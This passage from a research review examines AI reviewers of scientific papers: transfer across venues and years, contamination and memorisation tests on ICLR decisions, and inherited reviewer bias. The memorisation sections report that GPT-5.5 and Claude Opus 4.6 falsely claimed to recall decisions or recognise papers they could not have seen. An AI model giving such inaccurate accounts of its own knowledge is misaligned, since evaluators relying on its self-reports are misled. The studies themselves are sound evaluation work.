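| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | arXiv | 52% | 85% | 68.5% | 0.736 |

Each trained model outperforms Gemini on the source it was trained on but does worse than Gemini on the other. The advantage from training on decisions therefore does not transfer between the sources, even though both consist of machine-learning papers.

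The ICLR-trained model lost accuracy on papers from other conferences, but the different file formats do not seem to be the cause. The arXiv test set includes 105 ICLR papers, recompiled from their source code, and the model got 73.9% of these right. Given the small sample, that is at least as good as its usual result.

Lowering the model's threshold for acceptance barely improved its accuracy on papers from a new source, which suggests that the errors don't come simply from scoring all unfamiliar papers too low. Konan and colleagues chose the lower threshold using a small labelled sample from that source. The share of accepted papers the model identified rose from 50% to above 88%, but the share of rejected papers it identified fell from 78% to below 40%, so the average of the two stayed at about 64%. Even choosing the best threshold using the test answers barely helped.

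The AUC values explain why. Suppose the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow two normal curves of equal width. The best accuracy that any threshold can reach on a balanced test is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two transferred models this gives 66% and 61%, within two points of what they achieved with their original thresholds. The remaining errors come from accepted and rejected papers with overlapping scores, which no threshold can separate.

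This may not hold for the text version. When trained on ICLR, it identified only 28% of the accepted arXiv papers, and its accuracy was 59.5%. But its AUC was 0.723, about the same as on ICLR. By the same formula, a lower threshold could raise its accuracy to about 66%.

Surface features may account for some of the lost ranking ability. Konan and colleagues fitted simple regressions to each source and found that paper length had almost the same weight in both, but the weights of other features differed. A varied vocabulary was associated with acceptance at ICLR but made no difference in the arXiv data. A high share of recent citations was associated with acceptance at ICLR (weight 0.09) but with rejection in the arXiv data (−0.15). A model that learned such patterns from one source would misjudge papers from the other.

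The arXiv-trained model is right on nearly 90% of AAAI papers, well above the rough ceiling, while the prompted models are close to chance. The inferred rejections in the arXiv data may be easiest to recognise at AAAI, although AAAI's committees may also be more predictable than those of NeurIPS.

Konan and colleagues conclude that both models default to rejection when papers look unfamiliar. A venue that screened submissions with such a model would most likely err by rejecting good work of a kind missing from the training data. The experiment supports this for papers from unfamiliar venues, but it did not test unusual papers from a familiar venue. Gemini, which was not trained on either source's decisions, also missed almost half of the accepted arXiv papers, so part of the tendency to reject may come from the test set or the choice of threshold.

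### Changes from one year to the next

Standards also shift within a conference. Konan and colleagues trained models on ICLR papers from 2020 to 2025, again without 2024, and compared them with models whose training data included papers from 2026.

| Training data | Images, tested on 2025 | Images, tested on 2026 | Text, tested on 2025 | Text, tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without 2026 | 68.1% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
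| With 2026 | 70.9% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% |

Adding the 2026 papers to the training data raised the image model's accuracy by 3.9 points on 2026 papers and by 2.8 points on 2025 papers. The gain on 2025 papers cannot come from learning the standards of 2026. Only about one point of the gain is therefore specific to the new year, and the text model shows no such gain. With about 990 test papers from 2026, each accuracy figure for that year has a standard error of about 1.5 points. There is clear evidence that 2026 was harder to predict, but only weak evidence that training on papers from the same year solves the problem.

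One reason may be that the 2026 decisions came from a different process. Konan and colleagues report that ICLR cut the rebuttal period short that year and did not let authors and reviewers discuss the paper or reviewers raise their scores. In earlier years, both ratings and decisions reflected how well the authors had answered criticism. Area chairs had less of this information in 2026. The "accept" labels in the training data therefore come from two somewhat different procedures.

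The gap between the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers also narrowed, from 1.67 points in 2025 to 1.44 in 2026. The new rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap had already fallen from 1.93 in 2023 under the old rules.

For models trained on ratings, the change in the overall level of ratings matters more than the gap between accepted and rejected papers. The average rating of accepted papers fell from 6.47 in 2025 to 5.40 in 2026, and that of rejected papers from 4.80 to 3.96. A model that reproduced the 2025 ratings perfectly would have rated the 2026 papers about one point too high, even if it ranked them correctly. A model trained only on decisions avoids this error.

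Filtering out borderline papers did not help the models stay accurate on newer papers. Konan and colleagues tried training only on accepted papers with high ratings and rejected papers with low ones. When the training data excluded 2026 papers, this raised the image model's accuracy on 2025 papers by 1.6 points and lowered it on 2026 papers by 0.9, differences small enough to be chance. The researchers expect any model in actual use to need regular retraining.

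### Finance and accounting

Finance and accounting journals keep their referee reports confidential, so outside researchers cannot train a reviewing model on them or compare a model's reviews with them. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, therefore tested prompted models against the only public part of the process: whether a leading journal published the paper.

The researchers used papers from the 2024 annual meeting of the American Finance Association and six finance meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research. These conferences host the version presented there, so later revisions could not influence the result. GPT-4o read each paper four times, with a three-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, an overall score from 0 to 100, and scores from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition. The researchers averaged each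 paper's scores, then checked which papers one of the top three finance journals had published within two years.

Of the 276 papers in the main analysis, 18 (6.5%) had appeared in one of these journals. After controlling for length, number of authors and the authors' reputation, a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be among them, a 44% increase on the base rate. The standard error is 1.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 5.4 points.

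The outcome also differs from a reviewer's verdict, because a paper counts as unpublished whether the top journals rejected it, were still considering it after two years or never received it. All the papers had already passed a conference's selection, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

Lu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o could have memorised the outcomes. Its knowledge cutoff is 1 October 2023, and the first of the papers appeared in a journal on 28 October. In separate sessions, they asked the model whether each paper had been published. It gave a don't-know answer for 96% of papers when given the title, and for 90% when also given the authors. It claimed publication more often for papers that remained unpublished. Adding these claims to the analysis barely changed the coefficient on the score, from 0.495 to 0.491 or 0.466. Memory of the outcome is therefore unlikely to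 explain the result, although the training data could still have reflected the reputation of a working paper that circulated before the cutoff.

The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, while those for originality and significance did not. Lu and colleagues conclude that language models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. That conclusion is too strong with only 18 published papers. The coefficient is 0.69 for correctness (95% interval about 0.01 to 1.37) and −0.07 for originality (about −0.48 to 0.34). These intervals overlap, so the study does not firmly establish that the correctness scores are informative and the originality scores are not.

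Results with GPT-5 were similar, with coefficients of 0.68 for correctness and 0.39 for significance, though the second was not statistically significant. Some of the papers were published before GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, and the model correctly named the journal for four papers. The researchers dropped the two of these that had been submitted or online before the cutoff. Among 41 accounting papers, GPT-4o's overall score also predicted publication, but only five had appeared in a top accounting journal, too few for a reliable estimate with several control variables.

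### The MMReview benchmark

Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared prompted models across disciplines in *MMReview*. They collected 51,881 papers with reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS, the journal *Nature Communications* and similar sources, and selected 240 from 17 fields. Of these, 115 are in artificial intelligence, 63 in the natural sciences, 38 in engineering and 24 in the social sciences. The models reviewed each paper step by step, then rated it from 1 to 10.

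| Mean absolute error | Natural sciences | Engineering | Social sciences | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.67 | 3.67 | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.44 | 2.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.33 | 4.33 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 2.32 |

Gao and colleagues infer that the models' strengths vary by discipline, with most of the commercial models doing best in engineering. The numbers cannot support this inference. Every value for the natural sciences and engineering is a multiple of one third, which strongly suggests that each average rests on only three papers or a small multiple of three.

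The disciplines may also differ less than their names suggest. Gao and colleagues discuss an example from *Nature Communications* in which the reviews contain no numerical scores. If the journal's reviews usually lack scores, the ratings in this comparison come from ICLR and NeurIPS, and a paper labelled as chemistry or physics is probably a machine-learning paper about that subject.

The errors are also very large. On a scale from 1 to 10, a constant rating of 5.5 is never off by more than 4.5 points, but GPT-4o and Gemini were off by more than that on average in the natural sciences. Errors this large suggest that the models' ratings were poorly calibrated to the scale, and they are weak evidence about whether the models could tell strong papers from weak ones.

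### Trained models outside computer science

Trained reviewers have been tested much less in other fields. *REM-CTX* (2026) presents a reviewer trained by reinforcement learning, largely on material from NeurIPS and ACL. Its reviews scored significantly higher for computer science manuscripts than for biology ones (p = .003), which *REM-CTX* attributes to the training data. The scores measure the quality of the written reviews, so they do not show how well the model's verdicts would match those of biologists.

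The most encouraging result comes from *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 889 ICLR submissions and tested it on papers from Nature-family journals in the physical, biological and health sciences. The model lists criticisms but does not rate the paper. Precision is the share of its criticisms that are correct and bear on a main claim of the paper. Recall is the share of known valid criticisms that it finds, and F1 combines the two.

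| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on reviews | 34.0 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| After fine-tuning on good criticisms | 40.9 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 76.3 | 49.7 | 58.7 |

Fine-tuning on examples, the method behind OpenReviewer, helped only a little on these papers. Nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning that rewarded criticisms for being valid and for covering known problems. On reviews of computer code and legal contracts, fine-tuning alone made the model worse than before training, and reinforcement learning then raised it above its starting point. Checking a claim against its evidence is useful in any field, but copying ICLR criticisms may teach habits that suit ICLR papers.

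However, GPT-5.4 graded the answers on the Nature-family papers, and it had also labelled the training data and served as the teacher for one of the reward models. PaperCritic may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-5.4 scores highly. Ryu and colleagues repeated the grading with a Gemini model and found a similar score, but only on ICLR papers.

Two other studies trained models to judge research in other fields without using reviews. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned models to predict which of four prestige tiers a paper's journal belongs to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model reached 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of journal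 editors and editorial board members and an average of 31.1% for 11 prompted models.

The input for each paper was only a short summary of its research question and theoretical framing, without its methods or results, so these models could not check whether the research was sound. All of the papers had been published, so the models were also not trained to separate accepted from rejected work. Journals favour certain topics, and a model could infer a paper's tier from its topic without judging the idea. The main results come from a separate set of models for each field, so they show that the training method works in several disciplines but not that a model trained in one can judge papers in another.

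*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tests transfer between fields. Its two models learned from arXiv papers in computer science, mathematics, physics and other subjects to predict which of two papers would receive more citations. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the models chose correctly 56.3% and 70.6% of the time. These scores were only 3.1 and 5.6 percentage points higher than before training, a difference of five and nine pairs, too few to rule out chance.

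## Tests of whether AI reviewers remember papers and decisions

A model may do better on papers from a familiar conference because it has learned the conference's standards, or because the papers, their reviews or their decisions were in its training data. ICLR publishes all three, so either explanation could apply to most trained reviewers. Researchers have tested for memory mainly in prompted models. Some of these models recognise many papers, but there is little evidence that they use remembered decisions when they review.

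### How a paper can get into a model

The base model's original training data may have included a test paper, its reviews or its decision from the web. The model may also have memorised the paper's reviews during fine-tuning, if they were among the examples. The training data may instead contain only a near-copy of the paper, such as the version the authors submitted to the conference a year earlier.

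A model trained on a paper may not have memorised the decision. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, describe work that distinguishes leaks of test questions alone from leaks of questions with their answers. For a reviewer model, the answer is the rating or the decision. They also cite evidence that models do not always use what they have memorised.

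Some researchers also count reworded copies as contamination. Authors usually revise a paper before resubmitting it, so a search for identical files would miss the revised version. Yang and Wang looked for resemblance instead when they checked PaperScorer's test papers. Near-copies do not necessarily raise accuracy, because the conference usually rejected a resubmitted paper the first time, or the authors withdrew it. A model that remembered the earlier decision would lean towards rejection even if the new committee accepted the paper.

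Fine-tuning can also lead a model to reproduce text it memorised earlier. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models fine-tuned on one author's books reproduced passages from books by unrelated authors. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that such experiments measure memory of the original training data, not of the fine-tuning examples. Nobody appears to have tried this with peer reviews, but the finding means that a fine-tuned reviewer might recall a paper even if its base model does not.

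### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after the knowledge cutoff | Use of papers or decisions from the original training | Papers from some years are harder to judge |
| Recall from the title | Knowledge of the paper or its decision | Guessing, or a tendency to answer yes |
| Accuracy on recognised and unrecognised papers | Whether recall affects the verdict | Well-known papers are easier to judge |
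| Accuracy on training and held-out papers | Stored fine-tuning reviews or decisions | The two sets differ in difficulty |
| Search for copied review text | Stored reviews | Stock phrases and quotations from the paper |

Once researchers have identified the test items that a model may have seen, they can estimate how much those items raised its score. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) subtract the score on the remaining, "clean" items from the score on the whole test. If an AI reviewer gets 70% of all decisions right but only 66% on clean papers, the estimated gain is four percentage points. This difference doesn't prove that having seen the papers raised the score, because those papers might have been easier anyway. Training one model with the items and another without them measures the effect directly but takes more compute.

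Singh and colleagues compared ways of finding contaminated items in 13 general benchmarks. The longest passage an item shared with the training data usually indicated contamination better than the total of all shared fragments. Methods that required matches longer than eight tokens missed contamination that had affected scores.

A search for copied text also needs a baseline, because two reviews can share wording by chance. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows one way to set it. In its experiment, language models wrote new papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. It searched each generated paper for runs of 8 and 13 words shared with the original, ignored runs that also occurred in the abstract, and estimated chance overlap from a different published paper. The longest matches were reference entries and a table of dataset statistics, which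 gave no sign that the models had reproduced the originals from memory.

The amount of copying also depends on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a model called Comma produced at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data in 17.7% of outputs without a prompt, 13.6% of outputs when given an opening passage to continue, and only 0.9% of answers to generic requests. A reviewer model could therefore have memorised training reviews even if the reviews it writes under its normal prompt look original.

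### Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer

Sakana AI grades the papers written by The AI Scientist with a second system, the Automated Reviewer, which prompts OpenAI's o4-mini without training it on reviews. The model reads a paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, writes five separate reviews, and then, acting as an area chair, combines them into a decision.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared o4-mini's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model may have seen in training, and on a second set from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. For a human comparison, they used the two committees of the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and the other's as predictions. The last row of the table is this report's own calculation.

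| Measure | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% (±4) | 66% (±3) |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accepted papers found | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| F1 from accepting every paper | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Balanced accuracy fell by three points after the cutoff. The margins are 95% intervals, and the margin for the difference between two independent figures is

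√(4² + 3²) = 5

so the drop is 3 ± 5 points. The true difference could be anything from a gain of two points to a loss of eight. The counts that Yamada and colleagues used for their significance tests, 698 papers before the cutoff and 876 after it, give nearly the same range. The test therefore neither finds a small memory effect nor excludes one. Detecting a true difference of three points four times out of five would take about 3,800 papers from each period, half of them accepted.

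The 2025 result still matches the human figure, so Yamada and colleagues conclude that contamination may exist but has at most a minimal effect. Their conclusion does not follow, because the match does not show how much memory helped on the earlier papers.

The model found 83% of accepted papers in both periods, and the whole drop in performance came from accepting more of the rejected ones. Memory of acceptances would not produce this pattern. A model is most likely to have read about accepted papers, because other authors discuss and cite them, so losing that knowledge should make it miss more of them. Memory of public rejections could still explain the drop, as could a change in the mix of papers.

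The choice of settings may also explain some of the advantage on older papers. Yamada and colleagues chose the five-review version after it reached 77% in a smaller trial. The trial had the same share of rejections (65%) as the 2017–2024 set. If its papers came from that set, the chosen settings may have happened to suit them.

### The comparison with human reviewers

Yamada and colleagues describe the Automated Reviewer as performing on par with human reviewers. The 66% for humans measures how well one full NeurIPS committee predicted another's decisions on the same papers, whereas the Automated Reviewer predicted the decisions of a different conference, on different papers and mostly in different years. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact but argue that no better one is available.

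The committee also had to keep to a normal acceptance rate, while balanced accuracy favours accepting a larger share of papers than a conference can. The committee accepted 26% of the papers. The error rates in the table imply that the Automated Reviewer accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of the 2025 ones.

The two NeurIPS committees' decisions give an estimate of this advantage. Their balanced accuracy comes to 65.4%, slightly below the published 66%. If each committee's judgement is treated as a normally distributed score, a correlation of about 0.51 between the two scores reproduces the overlap in their decisions. Under this model, a second committee that could accept about 42% of the papers would reach a balanced accuracy of roughly 68%. The Automated Reviewer's results are still close to that, but they don't show that it would match a second committee at ICLR.

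The claim that it beats humans on F1 is much weaker. F1, which combines precision and recall, rises when a larger share of the test papers were accepted. Accepting every paper in the 2017–2024 set would score 0.52, which also beats the human score of 0.49. Yamada and colleagues report that the F1 difference is statistically significant, but note that the different sets of papers could explain it.

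### Whether authors' names gave the answers away

Konan and colleagues found authors' names on accepted papers in the 2022 data for The AI Scientist, and such names may also affect part of the newer test. The validation report does not specify which version of each PDF the Automated Reviewer read. Only the final versions of accepted ICLR 2024 papers are public, so any in the older set would have shown names unless someone removed them.

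If the names were more common among accepted papers in the older set than in the 2025 set, they could cause a drop in scores after the cutoff that could be mistaken for an effect of memorisation. If they were equally common in both, they could raise both scores.

The model cannot have relied heavily on names, though, because it wrongly accepted about half of the rejected papers. Its 66% on 2025 papers is also close to the 63–65% that Konan and colleagues got from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with cleaned files and a similar prompt. Names may have added a few points, but they are not needed to explain the result.

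### What GPT-5.5 recalled

Konan and colleagues tested memory more directly by asking GPT-5.5, in five ways, whether it remembered the decision on each of 93 test papers from ICLR 2025 and 107 from ICLR 2026. The model's knowledge cutoff of December 2025 falls after the 2025 decisions but before the 2026 ones.

| What the prompt contained | Claimed recall, 2025 | Correct when claimed, 2025 | Claimed recall, 2026 | Correct when claimed, 2026 |
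|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 79% | 7% | 50% |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 65% | 4% | 75% |
| Title and abstract, multiple choice | 33% | 65% | 0% | – |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 54% | 25% | 48% |
| Request worded as a web search | 44% | 51% | 25% | 48% |

The difference between the years suggests some of the recognition is real. But the model also claimed to remember decisions from 2026, which it could not have known, and many of its claims were therefore false.

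Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers whose decisions it claimed to remember. Its balanced accuracy, which corrects for this tendency, was 44% across several kinds of prompt, no better than guessing. When given only the title, the model was right on about 22 of 28 papers from 2025, which would be unlikely if it were choosing between "accept" and "reject" at random. It could have done this by recognising mostly accepted papers and answering "accept", but it may also have remembered a few decisions.

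Recognition matters for an evaluation if it helps the model judge the paper. Konan and colleagues counted a paper as recognised if GPT-5.5 claimed to recall its decision under at least one prompt. When reviewing the full papers, the model was right on 58% of the recognised ICLR papers and 65% of the others. For 2025 alone, it was right on 57% of the 74 recognised papers and 70% of the 18 others.

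Only 18 papers from 2025 were unrecognised, so the data cannot rule out an advantage of up to about 11 points for recognised papers. The definition of recognition also counts 44% of the 2026 papers as recognised, and mixing so many false claims of recognition with real ones would hide part of any effect.

Konan and colleagues' results also allow a comparison across the cutoff, which gives a tighter limit. GPT-5.5 was right on 61% of 339 papers from 2025 and 65% of 495 from 2026. The 95% interval for the difference, 2025 minus 2026, runs from −11 to 3 points. PaperScorer's image model, whose base model probably predates both sets of decisions, did 4.4 points better on 2025 papers than on 2026 papers, so the 2025 papers were probably easier. If GPT-5.5 had used remembered decisions, its advantage on the 2025 papers should have been even larger. Konan and colleagues state elsewhere that the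 prompted models as a group did worse on 2026 papers, but these figures do not show a drop for GPT-5.5.

They also asked GPT-5.5 to write abstracts from titles and found almost no overlap with the real ones. The average score on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, was at most 0.004. Unrelated abstracts share enough common words to score well above that, so the model probably declined most of the requests. This test is therefore weak evidence that the model had not memorised the abstracts.

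Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a cutoff of January 2025, claimed to recall decisions for at most 4% of the ICLR papers in a smaller sample of 50. This low rate fits its earlier cutoff. For papers from the 2024 arXiv test set, it claimed recall for 30% under the multiple-choice prompt and was right on 83% of those, but the 83% is based on only about six papers.

### What the Claude models recognised

Guo found much stronger recognition in November 2026. Guo gave models 60 titles from ICLR 2026 and 20 invented titles, each in a separate session. The ICLR titles included 15 each from orals (accepted papers chosen for a talk), posters (other accepted papers), rejections and withdrawals.

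Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of the real titles and none of the invented ones. It named a first author for 27 papers and was right every time. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and also named every first author correctly. Asking a model to name the author is a better test than asking whether it recognises the title, because a model that just tends to answer yes would not get the names right. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised one title, two Gemini 4 models recognised one and three, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none.

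Recognising a paper can be a clue to the decision even if the model does not remember the decision itself. Opus 5.5 recognised 10 orals, 8 posters, 6 rejections and 4 withdrawals. A program that accepted every recognised paper and rejected the rest would have a balanced accuracy of 63% without reading any of them. But orals are overrepresented in this sample, and the figure is 57% on posters and rejections alone. The sample is too small to establish how useful the clue would be at a conference.

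Guo also had the models review 39 decided papers in full and report whether they recognised each one. The table gives the number of papers each model accepted, and the last row is calculated from these counts.

| ICLR 2026 decision | Opus 4.6, recognised | Opus 4.6, others | Opus 5.5, recognised | Opus 5.5, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Poster | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
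| Rejected, average rating 5 or more | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Rejected, average rating 3 or less | – | 0 of 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 7 |
| Withdrawn | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% | 86% | 67% |

Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 papers that it said it recognised. At its acceptance rates for unrecognised papers with the same decisions, the expected number is

4 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/5 + 3 × 1/5 + 1 × 2/6 = 5.1

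Guo estimates the chance of accepting all 11 at 0.06%, allowing for uncertainty in those rates. But four of the 11 had been rejected or withdrawn, so the model was not correctly recalling the decisions on those four.

Opus 4.6 probably had no memory of these papers. Anthropic released it in February 2026, weeks after the decisions, and Guo's title probes flagged none of the 11. The model also reported recognising 19 submissions to ICLR 2027 that first appeared online three to nine months after its release. More likely, it rated the papers highly and reported recognising them because they resembled successful work. The rating came before the recognition question on the review form, so it may also have influenced the answer.

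Opus 5.5 evidently remembers papers, but this had no clear effect on its verdicts. It accepted 5 of the 14 papers that it recognised while reviewing, against 5.0 expected. Its balanced accuracy was 86% on those papers and 67% on the others. The different mix of decisions in the two groups accounts for the whole gap, as the recognised group contained more orals, which the model usually accepted anyway.

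Guo's counts also include 18 papers that Opus 5.5 recognised from the title and Opus 4.6 did not recognise at all. On these, balanced accuracy was 69% for Opus 5.5 and 66% for Opus 4.6. The sample is small, but Opus 5.5 showed no clear advantage from recognising the papers.

The findings for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models are therefore compatible. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 recognised papers without judging them measurably better, while Opus 4.6 favoured papers that it wrongly reported recognising. A model's report of recognition is a poor measure of its memory, and memory of a paper does not imply memory of its decision. All of these tests are too small to rule out small effects, and the results could differ for other models or for older and more famous papers.

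### Testing on decisions the model cannot know

The simplest way to rule out remembered decisions is to use papers decided after the model's knowledge cutoff. Georgantas (2026) did this in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* with AIPR, a reviewing system built on prompted GPT-5.4 models. The models' cutoff was August 2025, and ICLR released its 2026 decisions the following January. Georgantas also excluded papers that the system could link to a copy on arXiv, since the model might have known those papers or their authors.

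AIPR reached an AUC of 0.82 on 300 papers with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.87 on 100 of them with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 with only a one-paragraph prompt reached 0.80. A prompted model can therefore agree well with a conference's decisions without knowing them.

These values are higher than the AUCs of the prompted models in the PaperScorer study, which mostly fell between 0.63 and 0.71 on ICLR papers. The choice of papers may explain part of the difference, because a third of the accepted papers in Georgantas's sample were orals, which are easier to separate from rejections.

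Testing on later papers does not remove shortcuts from the files. Georgantas reports using the submitted PDFs, not the final versions, but the initial 2026 submissions are not public, so the files may contain revisions made during the rebuttal.

When researchers have no papers from after the model's training cutoff, they can include the model's claimed memories in the analysis, as Lu and colleagues did in their finance study. The false claims by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 show that this is a weaker control than testing on later papers. Guo uses a stricter control than a training cutoff by recording predictions before ICLR announces its 2027 decisions.

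### Reviews stored during fine-tuning

All of these probes concern prompted models. A literature search found no direct test of whether a fine-tuned reviewer had memorised the reviews it was trained on, either by comparing randomly chosen training and held-out papers or by looking for copied review text.

The closest experiment is in PaperScorer, which switched to a base model that could have seen the ICLR 2025 decisions. This tests only the base model's memory. Accuracy did not rise, which is evidence against a large effect. But only about 40% of the test papers came from 2025, so a five-point gain on those papers would raise overall accuracy by two points, which the difference between the two base models could hide.

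OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer did worse on newer papers, but this is also inconclusive evidence of memorisation, because the rating scale or the difficulty of the papers changed at the same time.

Memorising test examples can clearly raise scores in other tasks. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+ to find security flaws in code and added 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test examples to its training data. Its F1 score rose almost in line with the amount leaked. The effect may not be the same size for OpenReviewer, because it was trained for three passes through the data rather than ten, and a paper is much longer than a piece of code.

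### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly divide a few thousand papers from the same conference years into two groups, A and B. Researchers would fine-tune one reviewer on A and another on B, with the same additional papers in both training sets, and then test both reviewers on both groups. If a₁ is the accuracy of the reviewer trained on A and a₂ that of the reviewer trained on B, then

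memory effect = ½[(a₁(A) − a₂(A)) + (a₂(B) − a₁(B))]

Suppose the first reviewer is right on 72% of the papers in group A and 66% in group B, and the second is right on 67% in A and 69% in B. The memory effect is ½(5 + 3) = 4 points. The calculation cancels out any differences in difficulty between the groups and in general ability between the reviewers. If exactly one reviewer is right on about a fifth of the papers, 1,000 papers in each group would be enough to detect a three-point effect about four times out of five.

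Near-copies need a separate test. Before the main test, researchers could remove papers that resemble anything in the other group. They could then add earlier versions of some test papers to one AI reviewer's training data. The change in accuracy on those papers would measure the effect of resubmissions, including any tendency to repeat the earlier rejection.

Researchers could use the same two AI reviewers to test whether a model stores text from the reviews it trained on. For each paper, they would find the longest passage that a generated review shares with the paper's human reviews, excluding quotations from the paper. If reviews from the model trained on those human reviews share longer passages than reviews from the other model, the excess is copied text. They should repeat the comparison, prompting each model with the opening of a human review, because ordinary prompts may not elicit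 stored text.

Researchers could run easier versions of the copying test on existing models. Idahl and Ahmadi removed reviews by less confident reviewers from OpenReviewer's training data, so some papers have reviews both in and outside that data. If OpenReviewer's text shares longer passages with the included reviews than with the excluded ones, the model may have memorised the included reviews. The difference could also arise because confident reviewers write more like the model. Researchers could check this by comparing confident and less confident reviewers in the same way on papers published after the model's release.

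Another comparison could use two REMOR models that Taechoyotin and Acuna listed for public release, one fine-tuned on all of their roughly 16,000 reviews and the other on only the top tenth. If a paper had no review in the top tenth, only the first model was trained on its human reviews. Both models share a base model, so comparing them on such papers would largely cancel out anything the base model had already learned about the papers.

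## Bias inherited from human reviewers: ReviewAdvisor and the author-identity audits

A model trained to review papers may agree with human reviewers on new papers partly because it has learned their biases. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (Yuan, Liu and Neubig, 2021) tested its own trained model, ReviewAdvisor, for such biases. Most later studies of bias have tested prompted models instead, usually by changing the authors' names or institutions on a paper and checking whether the rating changes.

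### The ReviewAdvisor corpus and model

Yuan and colleagues collected 8,877 papers with 28,119 reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2020 and NeurIPS 2016 to 2019. All 3,333 rejected papers came from ICLR.

Yuan and colleagues labelled what each review discussed, using eight aspects: summary, motivation, originality, soundness, substance, replicability, comparison with other work, and clarity. Six students marked the relevant passages in 1,000 reviews and, except for summaries, noted whether each was positive or negative. "The results are new", for instance, counts as positive originality. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to label the remaining reviews. In a check of 300 samples, 93% of its labels were correct, and it found 85% of the passages it should have labelled. It missed criticism more often than praise, which makes all reviews look slightly more positive than they are.

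ReviewAdvisor is based on BART, a 2019 model, and was trained on 20,757 pairs of papers and reviews. BART can process only about 1,024 tokens at once, far less than a whole paper, so a program first selects sentences from the paper and BART turns them into a review. The version used for the main bias analysis used only the introduction. ReviewAdvisor gives no rating, so any bias has to be measured in the text of its reviews.

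Much of the text ReviewAdvisor generated was wrong. Human judges examined reviews of 28 papers and found that 33–44% of the evidence the system's different versions gave for their criticisms was valid, compared with 76% for human reviewers. Its summaries were more reliable, with 70–93% accuracy compared with 91% for humans.

ReviewAdvisor also overused phrases common among human reviewers. "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" appeared in more than 90% of generated reviews, although Yuan and colleagues report that its frequency in the training data was just over 10%. The model searches for the most probable wording, so a phrase that is merely common among reviewers can appear in almost every review it generates.

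### Measuring bias in the text of a review

Yuan and colleagues define an aspect score, AS, as the percentage of an aspect's mentions that are positive. A review that does not mention the aspect counts as neutral, or 50%. The disparity δ is the difference in this score between two groups of papers, and Δ compares the disparity in generated reviews with that in human ones:

δ = AS(group 0) − AS(group 1)

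Δ = δ(generated reviews) − δ(human reviews)

Suppose human reviewers praise the originality of 60% of papers by native English speakers and 55% of papers by non-native speakers, and the corresponding figures for the model's reviews are 80% and 56%. The disparity is 5 points for the human reviewers and 24 points for the model, so Δ is 19 points.

A Δ of zero means that the model's disparity equals the reviewers'. Perfect inheritance of their bias would produce this result, so it does not show that the model is fair. Other definitions have the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the correct score, which it suggests could be the average score given by a large group of experts. A model that copied a prejudice shared by all the experts would then count as unbiased.

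Yuan and colleagues compared 651 papers by "native" authors with 224 by "non-native" ones. They assigned these labels by looking up authors' likely nationality on a genealogy website and, if that suggested no English-speaking country, checking their institutions. They also compared 613 anonymous papers with 217 "named" ones, which had been posted publicly by their authors no later than about two weeks after the submission deadline. Reviewers could find out who had written the named papers, but the model did not receive this information.

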